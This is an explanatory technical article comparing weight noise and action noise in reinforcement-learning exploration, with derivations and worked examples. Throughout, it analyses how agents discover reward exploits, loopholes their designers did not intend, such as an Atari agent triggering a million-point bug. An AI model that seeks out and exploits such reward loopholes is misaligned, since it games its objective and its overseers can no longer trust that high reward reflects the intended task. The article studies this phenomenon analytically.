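# Noise in the weights and noise in the actions: how exploration produces consistent behaviour, and what that means for finding exploits

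## Where an agent's randomness enters and why it matters

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by acting. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Nobody shows it the right actions, so it has to gather its own data. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) points out that an agent visiting only a small part of its environment knows only that part, and so decides badly. Trying behaviour whose value is still unknown is called exploration, and the simplest way to produce it is to add randomness.

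A designer can add randomness to each action or to the weights, the numbers inside the neural network that chooses the actions. This decision changes the kind of behaviour the agent tries, and it may also affect which loopholes in a task the agent happens to find.

### A small game with a distant reward

An agent starts on square 2 of a row of 20 squares and moves one square left or right at each step. Every move that ends on square 1 earns a reward of 0.001, including a move left from square 1, which leaves the agent in place. Reaching square 20 earns a reward of 1. *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration* (Plappert, Houthooft and colleagues, 2017) tested agents on chains like this of various lengths. To keep the arithmetic easy, a game here lasts 18 moves, exactly enough to reach square 20 if every move is to the right.

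An agent's policy is the function that it uses to choose actions from what it observes. Here the policy is a neural network with weights θ. A deterministic policy always gives the same action in the same state, while a stochastic policy gives probabilities over actions, from which the agent draws one. A rollout is one run of the policy from start to end, which here is 18 moves. For a language model, a rollout is one complete response, and each action is the choice of the next token (a word or a piece of one). The return is the sum of the rewards in a rollout. Many methods multiply later rewards by a discount factor below 1, so that a reward counts for less the later it comes.

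Suppose the agent has found the small reward on square 1 and from then on only repeats the best behaviour it knows. It moves left every time and earns 0.018 per game. Further training does not help, because every new rollout is the same and none reaches square 20. The agent faces an exploration–exploitation trade-off, because it can find the larger reward only by deviating, but a deviation usually wanders right, falls short and earns less than 0.018.

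Deviating at random may not be enough either. If the agent tosses a fair coin at each move, it reaches square 20 only when all 18 tosses come up "right", which happens on average once in 262,144 games.

Some methods encourage exploration by giving the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, though Karino, Tanaka and colleagues (2018), in *Switching Isotropic and Directional Exploration with Parameter Space Noise*, caution that such a bonus can change which behaviour is optimal. Bonus methods also often use ordinary action noise, as Plappert and colleagues observe, so they too raise the question of where to put the noise.

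### One training step of each kind

A policy gradient is a training method that samples actions and raises the probability of those followed by more reward than expected. One step in its basic form, often called REINFORCE, goes as follows. Run N rollouts, drawing every action from the policy's probabilities. Record the return of each rollout, then change the weights:

θ ← θ + (α/N) Σᵢ Rᵢ Σₜ ∇ log π(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ; θ)

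The arrow means "replace the left side with the right side". The index i counts rollouts, and t counts steps within a rollout. Rᵢ is the return of rollout i, sᵢₜ is the state at step t, and aᵢₜ is the action the agent took in that state. π(a | s; θ) is the probability that the policy with weights θ takes action a in state s. ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ, the direction of change in the weights that increases a quantity fastest. The learning rate α scales each update to the weights. Most implementations subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected return, from Rᵢ, so that actions in rollouts with returns below the baseline become less likely.

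Suppose the policy for the 20 squares has a single weight, θ, where θ = 0 makes left and right equally likely and a higher θ makes right more likely. With the standard logistic formula for turning a weight into a probability, at θ = 0 each right move adds 1/2 to the inner sum and each left move subtracts 1/2. A rollout of 18 right moves would raise θ by 9α/N. But the agent will produce such a rollout only about once in 262,144 tries. Meanwhile, rollouts with many left moves collect the thousandths, so θ drifts towards left.

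Evolution strategies (ES) work on whole policies. The method scores many randomly perturbed copies of the weights by total reward and moves the weights towards the better copies. In the version that Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, applied to video games and simulated robots, one step has three parts:

1. Draw N perturbations ε₁, …, ε_N. Each is a list of independent random numbers, one per weight, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
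2. Run one rollout with the weights θ + σεᵢ for each i, and record its return Rᵢ. The number σ sets how large the perturbations are.
3. Set θ ← θ + α/(Nσ) Σᵢ Rᵢ εᵢ, where α is again the learning rate.

Each perturbation moves the weights in its own direction, in proportion to its return. Salimans and colleagues also evaluate perturbations in mirrored pairs, ε and −ε, and replace the raw returns with their ranks, so that a single extreme score does not dominate the update. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) uses an older, simpler variant, which sorts 798 perturbed copies by score and takes a weighted average of the best 50 perturbations.

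In the one-weight game, suppose the ES policy is deterministic and moves right whenever its weight is above zero. Suppose also that θ starts at 0, σ is 0.1, and the perturbations drawn are 1, −1, 0.5 and −0.5. The copies with positive weights walk straight to square 20 and return 1, while those with negative weights walk left and return 0.018. The sum Σ Rᵢεᵢ is 1.473, so θ rises by about 3.7α, and the policy now moves right after a single step with four rollouts.

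That contrast is real, but the game is unusually favourable to weight noise, because the correct action is the same on every square and a one-weight policy can only go always right or always left. Plappert and colleagues say of their own chain experiment that random changes to the weights are less likely to produce the right behaviour when the best action differs from state to state. The result also depends on the starting weight. If θ starts at −3σ, only about one copy in 740 moves right.

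Both updates use noise to turn a jagged objective into a smooth average that a gradient can climb. The policy gradient averages over random actions and ES averages over random weights, and Salimans and colleagues note that a designer can use both kinds of noise at once. Both methods also depend on the same kind of luck. ES can improve only if some perturbed copies score better than others, and a policy gradient learns nothing about a reward that none of its rollouts reached. But ES uses only a rollout's total reward, whereas conventional reinforcement learning, as Karino and colleagues stress, can use the information from every step.

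### Where the noise goes and how long it lasts

Discussions of the subject usually set "action noise" against "weight noise". The standard formulas, in the form that Raffin, Kober and Stulp (2020), in *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, give for continuous actions such as motor forces, show why that comparison can mislead:

action noise: aₜ = μ(sₜ; θ) + εₜ

weight noise: aₜ = μ(sₜ; θ + ε)

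Here μ is the deterministic policy and ε is Gaussian noise. In the formula for action noise, ε is outside the brackets and has a subscript t because the agent makes a new draw at every step. In the formula for weight noise, ε is inside the brackets and has no subscript, because the agent makes one draw at the start of the episode and keeps it to the end. A comparison of the two therefore varies both the place of the noise and its persistence, meaning the number of steps for which one random draw lasts.

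Methods usually keep weight noise fixed for a whole episode and redraw action noise more often, and there are reasons for this convention. Amin and colleagues list eleven uses of weight noise in policy-search methods and class ten of them as keeping one draw for a whole episode. They explain that a given weight may matter only in certain states, so a perturbation has to be tried in many states before its merit shows. Adding the same noise to every action for a whole episode, however, would leave most possible behaviours untried. Frequent draws let the agent try many variations within one episode, while a lasting draw lets it see where one variation leads in the long run.

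Noise in either the weights or the actions can be drawn once per episode or at every step, and all four combinations are in use. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes drawing weights per episode and actions per step as common practice, and adds that other options exist.

Noise in an agent's weights does not necessarily persist over many steps. *Noisy Networks for Exploration* (Fortunato, Azar and colleagues, 2017) introduced NoisyNet, a method motivated by the idea that a single change to the weights can change behaviour consistently over many steps. Yet one of its agents draws new noise before every action. This agent builds on the Deep Q-Network (DQN), a method that estimates the future return of each possible action and picks the action with the highest estimate. The policy-gradient agent keeps each draw for a short run of steps between updates.

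Action noise can also persist across steps. The Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process generates noise that drifts slowly, so neighbouring steps receive similar noise. State-dependent exploration instead adds a random function of the state to each action. Raffin and colleagues redraw that function's parameters every n steps, so n controls how long the noise persists. Setting n to 1 gives ordinary step-by-step noise, and setting it to the episode length gives one draw per episode.

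| | New draw at every step | One draw for many steps or a whole rollout |
|---|---|---|
| **Noise in the actions** | Gaussian noise on each action; occasional random actions (ε-greedy); sampling from the policy's probabilities | Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise; state-dependent exploration with large n (Raffin and colleagues) |
| **Noise in the weights** | NoisyNet with DQN (Fortunato and colleagues) | ES (Salimans and colleagues); one perturbed policy per episode (Plappert and colleagues) |

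The methods in the right-hand column tend to produce temporally consistent behaviour, meaning that the agent's deviations from its current policy at different steps are related rather than independent. Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise relates deviations at steps that are close in time, whatever the agent observes. With a fixed perturbation of a deterministic policy, the deviation depends on the state, so the agent takes the same action every time it returns to the same state within the episode, as Plappert and colleagues emphasise. State-dependent exploration shares that property even though it adds noise to the action, and Amin and colleagues report that it is equivalent to weight noise for linear policies. The table's two rows are therefore less distinct than the formulas suggest.

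### Short exploits and long ones

An exploit is a way of getting reward that the task's designer did not intend, such as using a bug in a game. "Exploitation" in the exploration–exploitation trade-off is a separate idea and only means using what the agent already knows.

Exploits differ in how much the agent must do to reach them. Suppose a programming error in the game of 20 squares gives the full reward to any agent that presses a useless third button on the first move. Almost any noise will soon produce that one action. Now suppose the error gives the reward only after a particular sequence of presses. If the agent chooses each required action with probability q, independently of its other choices, it completes a sequence of k actions with probability qᵏ. With q = 0.1, a one-step exploit turns up in one rollout in ten and a six-step exploit in one in a million.

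A long exploit can still be easy to find if the current policy already favours the required actions. With q = 0.9, the policy completes an 18-step sequence in about 15% of rollouts. Ordinary rewards along the way can also teach part of the sequence. An ES agent that Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained on the Atari game Q*bert first completed the first level, as the designers intended, and then jumped between platforms to set off a bug worth almost a million points. Exploits are hard to find when the sequence is both improbable under the current policy and unrewarded until the end. The formula qᵏ also assumes independent choices, but choices that share a persistent draw are not independent.

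### Three claims and the evidence that bears on them

The idea that weight noise helps agents find long exploits combines three claims, each of which could fail while the one before it holds.

The first claim is that weight noise gives consistent deviations. This can be derived for a given network, if we know how long the noise persists, because it concerns only how a change in θ affects the actions at different steps. The derivation doesn't guarantee that the consistent behaviour is worth trying. On some Atari games, Salimans and colleagues found that randomly perturbed networks tended to take the same action whatever was on the screen, which is consistent but mostly useless. They had to change how the network normalises its inputs to get a wider variety of actions.

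The second claim is that consistent deviations reach distant rewards more often. Arithmetic can settle this for a specific game such as the row of squares, but not for games in general, because the answer depends on whether the rewarded behaviour resembles the kind of deviation that the noise produces. The useful evidence is therefore a controlled comparison of weight noise and action noise, with the same learner, task and noise strength. Matching the strength takes care because a number added to a weight and a number added to an action are not on the same scale. Plappert and colleagues measure how far the perturbed policy's actions stray from the unperturbed policy's, then raise or lower σ by about 1% at a time until the distance matches that of the action noise. Even a matched comparison may change both placement and persistence, so crediting the result to persistence requires an experiment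 that varies persistence alone.

The third claim is that methods using weight noise therefore find long exploits that policy gradients miss. Much of the evidence consists of reported exploits. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects anecdotes from evolutionary computation researchers, including the Q*bert bug and a simulated aircraft-braking system in which the search almost immediately found a loophole in the force calculation. Such reports prove that a method can find an exploit, but not how often it does, because people write down the striking runs and seldom count the uneventful ones. The reports also don't identify the cause, because ES and policy gradients differ in more than their noise. Salimans and colleagues' ES uses no discounting, and Chrabaszcz and colleagues left large rewards unclipped, whereas reinforcement learning researchers sometimes clip them.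 Either difference could draw an agent towards a bug worth a million points. To show that the noise is the cause, researchers would need to train both kinds of method on the same exploitable task, report every run, and show that the advantage shrinks when the noise persists for less time.

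## How one change of weights links deviations at many steps

Algebra is enough to check the first claim, that weight noise gives consistent deviations, at least for simple policies. *State-Dependent Exploration for Policy Gradient Methods* (Rückstieß, Felder and Schmidhuber, 2008) illustrates the idea with a robot that has a set time to get out of a labyrinth. Its current policy is to drive straight ahead, and it finds out whether it escaped only at the end of the episode. If the robot adds fresh noise to its steering at every step, it wiggles and occasionally gets free. If it instead draws one random rule at the start, such as "if there is a wall ahead, veer a little left", and follows that rule until time runs out, it veers left at every wall, which is much more likely to get it out.

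Their method, state-dependent exploration, produces such rules with the formula

a = f(s; θ) + ε̂(s; θ̂)

The first term is the action that the current policy chooses in state s. The second is an offset that the agent computes from the state using separate random parameters θ̂. The agent draws θ̂ from a normal distribution at the start of the episode and keeps it fixed, so the same state always gets the same offset. If the offset function is continuous, similar states get similar offsets.

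For linear policies, state-dependent exploration is equivalent to weight noise. The policy multiplies the state s by a weight matrix Θ, the offset function multiplies it by a random matrix Θ̂, and the sum is (Θ + Θ̂)s, the same action a policy with perturbed weights would produce. For other policies the two can differ. Rückstieß, Sehnke and colleagues (2010), in *Exploring Parameter Space in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a policy with perturbed weights can only produce actions that the same kind of network could produce with some setting of its weights. An added offset doesn't have this limit. If the network's output always lies between 0 and 1, an offset can still push the action above 1.

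In many tasks the agent rarely sees exactly the same state twice, so repeating an offset whenever a state recurs provides only modest consistency. How deviations in different states are related matters more.

### The covariance of two deviations

Take a policy that computes its action as a = θᵀφ(s). Here φ(s) is a list of numbers, called features, that describe the state, and θ is a list of weights of the same length. The policy multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. Now add noise ε to the weights, where each entry of ε is an independent random number with mean 0 and variance σ². The action becomes

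(θ + ε)ᵀφ(s) = θᵀφ(s) + εᵀφ(s)

so the deviation in state s is εᵀφ(s). To see how the deviations in two states s and s′ are related, we compute their covariance. Both deviations are zero on average, so the covariance is the average of their product:

Cov = E[φ(s)ᵀ ε εᵀ φ(s′)] = σ² φ(s)ᵀφ(s′)

The last step of the derivation works because different entries of ε are independent, so their products average to zero and only the squared entries remain, each averaging σ². The result is σ² times the dot product of the two feature lists. The deviations in two states are therefore correlated if the states share large features and uncorrelated if they have no features in common. With independent action noise, the covariance between the deviations at any two steps is zero, even if the agent is in the same state both times.

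The policy's features determine how the deviations at different states are correlated. For example, suppose the state is a position x on a line and the policy has two features, the constant 1 and x itself. The covariance of the deviations at positions x and x′ is then σ²(1 + xx′). Dividing by the two standard deviations gives a correlation of about 0.99 between positions 1 and 0.8, 0 between 1 and −1, and −0.6 between 2 and −2. In the last case, weight noise that pushes the action up at one position tends to push it down at the other.

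Setting s′ = s in the formula gives the variance of the deviation in a single state, which is σ² times the squared length of φ(s). The same weight noise can therefore cause larger deviations in some states than in others. In *Generalized Exploration in Policy Search*, van Hoof, Tanneberg and Peters (2017) trained a controller to bring a sliding mass to rest at a target point, using the mass's position and velocity as features. Both are zero when the mass is at rest at the target, so weight noise has less effect as the mass approaches that state. They suggest this is one reason weight noise worked better there than lasting noise added to the action, which can easily carry the mass past the target.

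So far the agent has kept one draw for the whole episode. van Hoof and colleagues also let the weights drift, by mixing the previous step's weights with a fresh draw at every step. A number β between 0 and 1 sets the share of the fresh draw. If every weight has noise variance σ², their covariance between steps j and k becomes

σ² φ(sⱼ)ᵀφ(sₖ) (1 − β)^|j−k|

With β = 0 the agent keeps one draw throughout, and with β = 1 it makes an independent draw at each step. In the formula, the dot product measures how much the two states have in common, and the power of 1 − β measures how much of the earlier draw is left. Consistency requires both factors, because the formula multiplies them and deviations are unrelated if either is zero.

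### From a linear policy to a neural network

A neural network's output is not a weighted sum of fixed features, but for small changes in the weights it behaves almost as if it were. Let g(s) be the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, which lists how much the output in state s changes per unit change in each weight. Then

μ(s; θ + ε) ≈ μ(s; θ) + εᵀg(s)

This has the same form as before, with g(s) in place of φ(s), so the covariance of two deviations is approximately σ² g(s)ᵀg(s′). (The dot product is known as the neural tangent kernel.) Deviations in two states are related when the same weights influence the output in both. A weight that only matters when an enemy is on the screen contributes nothing to the covariance of the deviations in two states without enemies.

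The approximation ignores the curvature of the network, so it gets worse as the noise grows. It can also fail completely, because large noise can switch on parts of the network where the gradient at the current weights is zero. Many networks use units that output θx when that number is positive and 0 otherwise. With θ = −1 and x = 1, the output is 0 and stays at 0 if θ changes slightly, so the gradient is 0 and the approximation predicts no deviation. But adding 1.5 to θ turns the unit on and gives an output of 0.5.

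Whether the noise counts as large depends on the number of weights. If a network has d weights, the typical length of ε is σ√d, which for a million weights is 1,000σ. The part of ε along any one chosen direction is typically only σ in size, so most of the noise goes into changes other than the one that would help. This is one way to understand Raffin and colleagues' warning that exploring through the weights becomes harder as the number of weights grows, and Karino and colleagues' warning that noise of equal strength in every direction can be inefficient in deep networks. Layers also differ in how sensitive they are to noise. Plappert and colleagues handle this with layer normalisation, which rescales the signals within each layer so that a single σ can work for the whole network.

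Reducing σ makes the approximation accurate again but leaves little exploration. *Diverse Exploration via Conjugate Policies for Policy Gradient Methods* notes that small perturbations preserve the policy's performance, while large ones explore more but may ruin it.

This 2019 paper proposes a method meant to escape it by choosing a few perturbations that differ as much as possible within a small region of weights.

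Many agents choose among separate actions, such as the buttons of a game controller, so a small change in the network's output often leaves the action unchanged. The agent presses a different button only if the deviation is large enough to change which button it ranks highest. Related deviations at different steps still matter, but their effect depends on how often they are all large enough to change the action.

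Also, the covariance describes only how the agent responds to given states. Once an action changes, the agent reaches different states, and the difference can grow. Rückstieß and colleagues warn that small changes to a policy can lead to unforeseen and unstable behaviour. A walking robot that leans slightly further forward at every step may walk faster or fall over.

### How related deviations add up

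Suppose each deviation has a typical size (standard deviation) of 1, and the deviations add up, as when each action moves the agent a short distance. The variance of the total is the sum of the covariances over all ordered pairs of steps, including each step paired with itself. For 100 steps there are 10,000 such pairs.

With independent noise, only the 100 pairs that match a step with itself contribute, each adding 1, so the variance of the total is 100 and its typical size is the square root, 10. If the agent makes one draw and the deviation is the same at every step, all 10,000 pairs add 1, and the typical total is 100. The noise at each step is equally strong in both cases, but the single draw typically moves the agent ten times as far from its usual path. This ratio grows with the square root of the number of steps, so over 10,000 steps it would be 100.

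Drifting noise falls in between. If the correlation between neighbouring steps is 0.9 and shrinks by the same factor with each further step (β = 0.1 in the formula above), the typical total over 100 steps is about 41.

van Hoof and colleagues saw this pattern in their sliding-mass task. Before any learning, the positions of the mass spread out more over time when the noise lasted longer, while frequently redrawn noise tended to produce a random walk. They describe the effect of frequent redrawing as "washing out", because successive perturbations cancel before they have much effect.

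A larger total deviation does not always help. The lasting draw is as likely to move the agent 100 units in the wrong direction as in the right one, and each rollout tests only one draw. In a task where the agent must stay near a fixed point, such as keeping a pole upright, a deviation that accumulates may end the episode early.

### Ten right moves in a corridor

An agent reaches a reward at the end of a corridor only if every step is correct, so the total deviation across steps is not enough to determine whether it succeeds. Suppose the agent must move right 10 times in a row, and the game ends the first time it moves left. The current policy moves left on every square. On any given square, noise makes the agent move right with probability 0.05, which happens when the deviation there exceeds 1.645 standard deviations.

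With independent action noise, the chance of success is 0.05¹⁰, or about one game in ten trillion. Weight noise gives the same 0.05 chance on each square, but the chance of success also depends on how strongly the deviations on different squares are correlated.

A simple model gives every pair of squares the same correlation ρ. The deviation on square i, in standard deviations, is

√ρ · u + √(1 − ρ) · vᵢ

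where u is a random number that all the squares share and vᵢ is one that belongs to square i alone. All of them come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A linear policy behaves in this way if it has one feature that is the same on every square and another feature for each individual square. For a given u the squares are independent, so we can compute the chance of ten right moves for each value of u and then average over u.

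| Correlation between squares | Chance of ten right moves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | about 0.014 |
| 0.5 | about 0.0003 |
| 0 | about 10⁻¹³ |

At a correlation of 1, an agent that goes right on the first square goes right on every square. At 0.9, it needs a fairly large u to make up for the differences between squares. It completes the corridor less than once in 10,000 games with u = 1.645, but about 90% of the time with u = 2.5. Averaged over all values of u, it succeeds in roughly one game in 70. Even at a correlation of 0.5, it succeeds in about one game in 3,000, which is billions of times more often than with independent noise.

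These figures depend on how correlated the deviations are across squares, whether the noise is in the weights or the actions. An agent that added one constant random offset to all its actions for the whole game would also succeed with probability 0.05. Adding independent noise to the actions at each step of a policy with perturbed weights reduces the correlation. If the deviations are perfectly correlated and the added noise has equal variance, the correlation falls to 0.5. If the chance of a right move on each square stays at 0.05, the probability of success then drops from 0.05 to about 0.0003.

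The last row of the table shows that persistent noise doesn't always help. If the policy has a separate weight for each square and no shared weights, the agent gains nothing by keeping its noise fixed for the entire game, because it visits each square only once and the draws for different squares are unrelated.

In *Successor Uncertainties*, Janz, Hron and colleagues (2018) prove a closely related result for agents that add randomness to their value estimates. At the start of each episode, such an agent draws a random value estimate for every action in every state. It keeps these estimates for the whole episode and always takes the action with the highest estimate. If the estimates are independent and symmetric around the same value within each state, the chance of any given sequence of L actions is at most 2⁻ᴸ. For ten actions that is 1 in 1,024, no better than tossing a coin at each step.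 Their example is a task in which the agent must move up L times without a mistake. Each state has its own input, and which of the two actions means "up" varies at random from state to state, so a general preference for one action doesn't help.

Their own method restores the link by describing each action through the states the agent expects to visit afterwards. Two moves on the same path lead to many of the same later states, so they share features even if the agent must press different buttons to make them. A single random draw that makes the end of the path look valuable then raises the estimates for moves all along it. This can work only after the agent has learned where its actions lead.

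### Sequences that need opposite deviations

People sometimes credit weight noise with precision, which is right if precision means holding a steady change. Karino and colleagues, for example, argue that action noise works poorly for tasks that need subtle positioning because it disturbs the agent at every step. Suppose a robot must push between 0.5 and 1.5 standard deviations harder than its current policy does, for 20 steps in a row. A single draw that lasts all 20 steps falls in that range about 24% of the time, while twenty independent draws, one per step, all fall in it less than once in a trillion attempts.

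Linked deviations can make an exact pattern of different changes less likely. Suppose a machine has a lever that the current policy leaves alone. The agent pushes the lever if its deviation is above 1.645 standard deviations and pulls it if the deviation is below −1.645, so each happens with probability 0.05. An exploit requires a push in one state and a pull in the next, but the network represents the two states so similarly that their deviations have a correlation of 0.9.

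Independent action noise produces the push and the pull with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or about once in 400 tries. With weight noise the probability is below 10⁻¹³, because the two deviations would have to differ by at least 3.29 standard deviations, but at this correlation they typically differ by only 0.45. This makes two correct actions about as unlikely as ten were in the corridor. Even at a correlation of 0.5, the probability is at most 0.0005, a fifth of the probability under action noise.

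Weight noise makes two pushes in these states about 13 times more likely than independent noise does (0.032 against 0.0025). The added probability comes from the mixed sequences.

In the extreme case, an exploit needs two different actions in response to exactly the same observation, such as a push the first time and a pull the second. A deterministic policy with fixed weights can never do this, however much noise was added to the weights, but action noise can make it happen. The restriction does not apply in the same way to a policy that also takes its own past actions as input, because it can tell the two occasions apart.

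For a linear policy we can say exactly which patterns weight noise favours. Choose a set of states and the deviation required in each. Usually many different weight changes would produce those deviations, and one of them is the shortest. If its length is ℓ, the probability density of the pattern is proportional to

exp(−ℓ² / 2σ²)

when we compare different patterns over the same states. The density falls very quickly as ℓ grows, so weight noise mostly tries patterns that a short change in the weights can produce.

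Suppose both feature lists in the lever example have length 1. Raising both actions by 1 takes a weight change of length 1.03. Raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 takes a change of length 4.47, because it relies on the small difference between two nearly identical states. With σ = 1, weight noise gives the second pattern a density about 13,000 times lower than the first. Independent action noise makes the two patterns equally likely.

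This narrows the warning from Plappert and colleagues about tasks in which the best action differs from state to state. Different actions are a problem only when the network needs a large change in its weights to produce them. Weight noise therefore gives the agent a consistent tendency but does not help it find an arbitrary exact sequence of actions. It makes a long exploit easier to find only to the extent that a small change in the weights can produce that exploit.

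### How existing skills bring long sequences within reach

In a trained network, a small change in the weights can sometimes produce a long and varied sequence of actions, because the network already contains most of what the sequence needs. Suppose a game-playing network has learned two skills. Skill A walks past ladders, and skill B walks up to a ladder, climbs it and jumps off at the top. The network combines them as

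μ(s) = (1 − p) A(s) + p B(s)

where A(s) and B(s) are the actions that the two skills would choose, and p is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with a single weight w. At present p is close to 0, so the agent ignores ladders.

The gradient of the action with respect to w is proportional to B(s) − A(s), the deviation the agent needs in each state to switch from one skill to the other. If climbing requires a push in one state and a pull in the next, raising w produces both. Two screens that look almost the same to a person may have opposite gradients with respect to w, because earlier training taught the network to treat them differently. The limit on opposite deviations depends on how similar the network's gradients are in the two states, and training can change those gradients.

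If a switch replaces the gradual mixture and selects skill B whenever w is above zero, then with w at −0.1 and σ at 0.1, the noise flips the switch in about 16% of rollouts. In those rollouts, the agent carries out the whole of skill B. If the skill takes 20 actions and independent action noise would produce each of them with probability 0.05, the probability of completing the sequence through action noise is about 10⁻²⁶.

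The same reasoning applies to learned features in general, though real networks rarely have such a clean switch. A weight that connects a feature for detecting ladders to the action of moving towards them affects behaviour at every ladder in the game. An untrained network has no such feature, so noise in its weights links deviations in states that merely have similar pixels. In their Atari agents, Plappert and colleagues add noise only to the layers after the image-processing layers, so the noise changes how the agent responds to its learned features but not the features themselves.

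The example also assumed that noise in the other weights does no harm, but in practice the draw that flips the switch disturbs the weights that make up skill B too. If σ is too small, the switch almost never flips. At σ = 0.02, flipping it takes a draw five standard deviations from the mean, which happens about once in 3.5 million rollouts. If σ is too large, the agent heads for the ladder and then falls off it. Whether any σ avoids both problems depends on how close the switch is to flipping and how well the skill tolerates noise. For an exploit that resembles nothing the agent has practised, there may be no switch to flip.

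## From one lucky rollout to a learned behaviour

When an agent finds a rewarding sequence by chance, it is no more likely to find it again than it was the first time until training changes the weights, because each rollout uses different noise. How quickly the agent learns the sequence depends on how its training method assigns credit. A policy gradient divides the credit among the actions of the successful rollout, while ES divides it among the weights.

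Suppose an agent must move right ten times in a row to complete a corridor, and its policy has a separate weight for each square and moves right with probability 0.5 on every one. It completes the corridor on average once in 1,024 games. After the first success, the policy gradient makes each of the ten moves slightly more likely. If the probability on each square rises to 0.55, the agent completes the corridor about once in 400 games. The small gains multiply across the ten moves, so each success makes the next more likely.

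ES instead adds part of the winning perturbation to the weights, so more copies in the next round behave like the winner.

Both methods also reinforce actions or weight changes that had nothing to do with the success. If only 10 actions in a 200-step rollout mattered, the policy gradient still makes the other 190 more likely. ES likewise shifts all of a model's million weights even if only a few mattered. These irrelevant changes cancel out only when the method averages over many rollouts, so policy gradients tend to need more rollouts as the number of steps grows, and ES tends to need more as the number of weights grows.

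### Running the lucky policy again

If the policy is deterministic, the current weights, the noise size σ and the random seed are enough to rebuild a perturbed copy exactly. Salimans and colleagues use this to spread ES over more than a thousand processors. Each processor has the others' seeds, so it sends out only the return of its rollout, and the rest reconstruct the perturbation that produced it. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) do the same with language models in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*. They always take the model's most probable next token, so that any difference in score comes from the weights.

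When action noise leads to a success, all that remains is a list of states and actions. A researcher can save the seed and replay the same actions, but the replay can't adjust if the game starts one frame later. To turn the success into a policy, training has to make each action more likely in the state where it occurred.

A rebuilt copy responds to what it observes, but it may not succeed again if the surroundings vary. Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested each trained Atari policy in 30 games that began with a random number of idle moves, up to 30. Their best Q*bert policy averaged 263,242 points with a standard deviation of 433,050. Those figures are consistent with a policy that uses the same weights in every game but triggers the million-point bug in only about one game in four and scores modestly in the rest.

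### The cost of long rollouts

Salimans and colleagues compare how noisy the two gradient estimates are. If each action has only a weak correlation with the return, and the policy gradient uses a good baseline, the variances are approximately

policy gradient: Var[R] · Var[Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ)]

ES: Var[R] · Var[ε/σ]

Here R is the return, and the other symbols are as in the update rules. If both methods explore to a similar extent, Var[R] is about the same for both, and the methods differ in the second factor. For the policy gradient, this factor is the variance of a sum with one uncorrelated term per step, so it grows nearly in proportion to the rollout's length. ES makes one draw per rollout, so its second factor doesn't depend on the length. *Efficient Sample Reuse in Policy Gradients with Parameter-based Exploration* (2013) reports the same property for an earlier relative of ES that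 also draws its weights once per rollout.

In the one-weight game of 20 squares, each move adds either 1/2 or −1/2 to the sum, which gives a variance of 1/4 per move. The total variance is 4.5 for 18 moves and 450 for 1,800 moves. Averaging over N rollouts divides the variance by N, so the longer game needs 100 times as many rollouts for an equally precise estimate.

This argument covers only the noise in the gradient estimate. If one weight influences every step and the return depends on the policy's overall tendency, the true gradient can also grow with the number of steps, so the policy gradient's disadvantage is smaller than the variance alone suggests.

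Salimans and colleagues tested whether ES is insensitive to episode length by varying the frame-skip in the Atari game Pong, which is how many frames the game repeats each action for before the agent chooses again. A frame-skip of 1 requires about four times as many decisions as a frame-skip of 4 for the same stretch of play. ES learned about equally fast at settings of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and each run converged after around 100 updates.

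The test covers one fairly easy game and a fourfold range of lengths. It includes no policy gradient for comparison, so it supports only the half of the argument about ES. Frame-skip also affects how long action noise persists, because a noisy action repeated for four frames lasts four times as long. If a policy gradient did worse at a frame-skip of 1, the cause could therefore be noisier estimates, less persistent exploration, or both.

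Policy-gradient methods have several ways to reduce their disadvantage:

- **Baselines.** Subtracting the expected return reduces the first factor in the formula, but the second still grows with length.
- **Crediting only later rewards.** An action can't affect rewards that came before it. Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients*, use an estimator that leaves those rewards out, because the basic REINFORCE form has a larger variance. It doesn't help when the only reward comes at the very end, since every action precedes it.
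- **Discounting.** With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its value, and one 1,000 steps away for 0.004%. Each action then answers mainly for the next hundred steps or so, which shortens the effective rollout. But the agent also becomes nearly blind to a reward at the end of a long sequence.
- **Value functions.** A value function estimates the future return from each state. Once the agent has learned that square 15 usually leads to the large reward, it can credit a move onto square 15 immediately, without waiting for the rest of the game. Before the first success, though, the estimate contains no trace of the reward, and a wrong estimate biases the gradient.

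Salimans and colleagues conclude that ES is attractive when rollouts are long, actions have lasting effects and there are no good value estimates. A long exploit that is rewarded only at the end fits this description well, if some perturbed copy has found it.

### The cost of many weights

Vemula, Sun and Bagnell (2019), in *Contrasting Exploration in Parameter and Action Space*, derive limits on the number of samples each kind of search needs. Up to constant factors, the limits are

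weight noise: d² / τ³

action noise: p²H⁴ / τ⁴

where d is the number of weights, p is how many numbers make up one action, and H is the number of steps. The tolerance τ says how close the search must come to a stationary point, where small changes in the weights no longer alter the expected return. More precisely, the squared length of the gradient must average no more than τ.

The number of weights doesn't appear in the second formula because a search in action space only has to find which actions are better. The designer knows the network, so the program can calculate how to change the weights to produce those actions. A search in weight space doesn't use that knowledge.

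For a task with 100 steps, two numbers per action and τ = 0.1, the action-noise formula gives 4 × 10¹², whatever the size of the network. The weight-noise formula gives 10⁷ for a policy with 100 weights, which is 400,000 times lower, and 10¹⁵ for a policy with a million weights, which is 250 times higher. The two formulas are equal at about 63,000 weights. Both omit constant factors, so these numbers illustrate how the formulas grow but can't be used to predict where the crossover falls in a real task.

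The proofs require the expected return to change smoothly with the weights and the total reward to stay below a fixed limit however long the task lasts. For action noise, they also require that the policy's output not change too abruptly with its weights and that the future return vary smoothly with each action. An exploit that starts only when a button press switches from one choice to another can violate these conditions.

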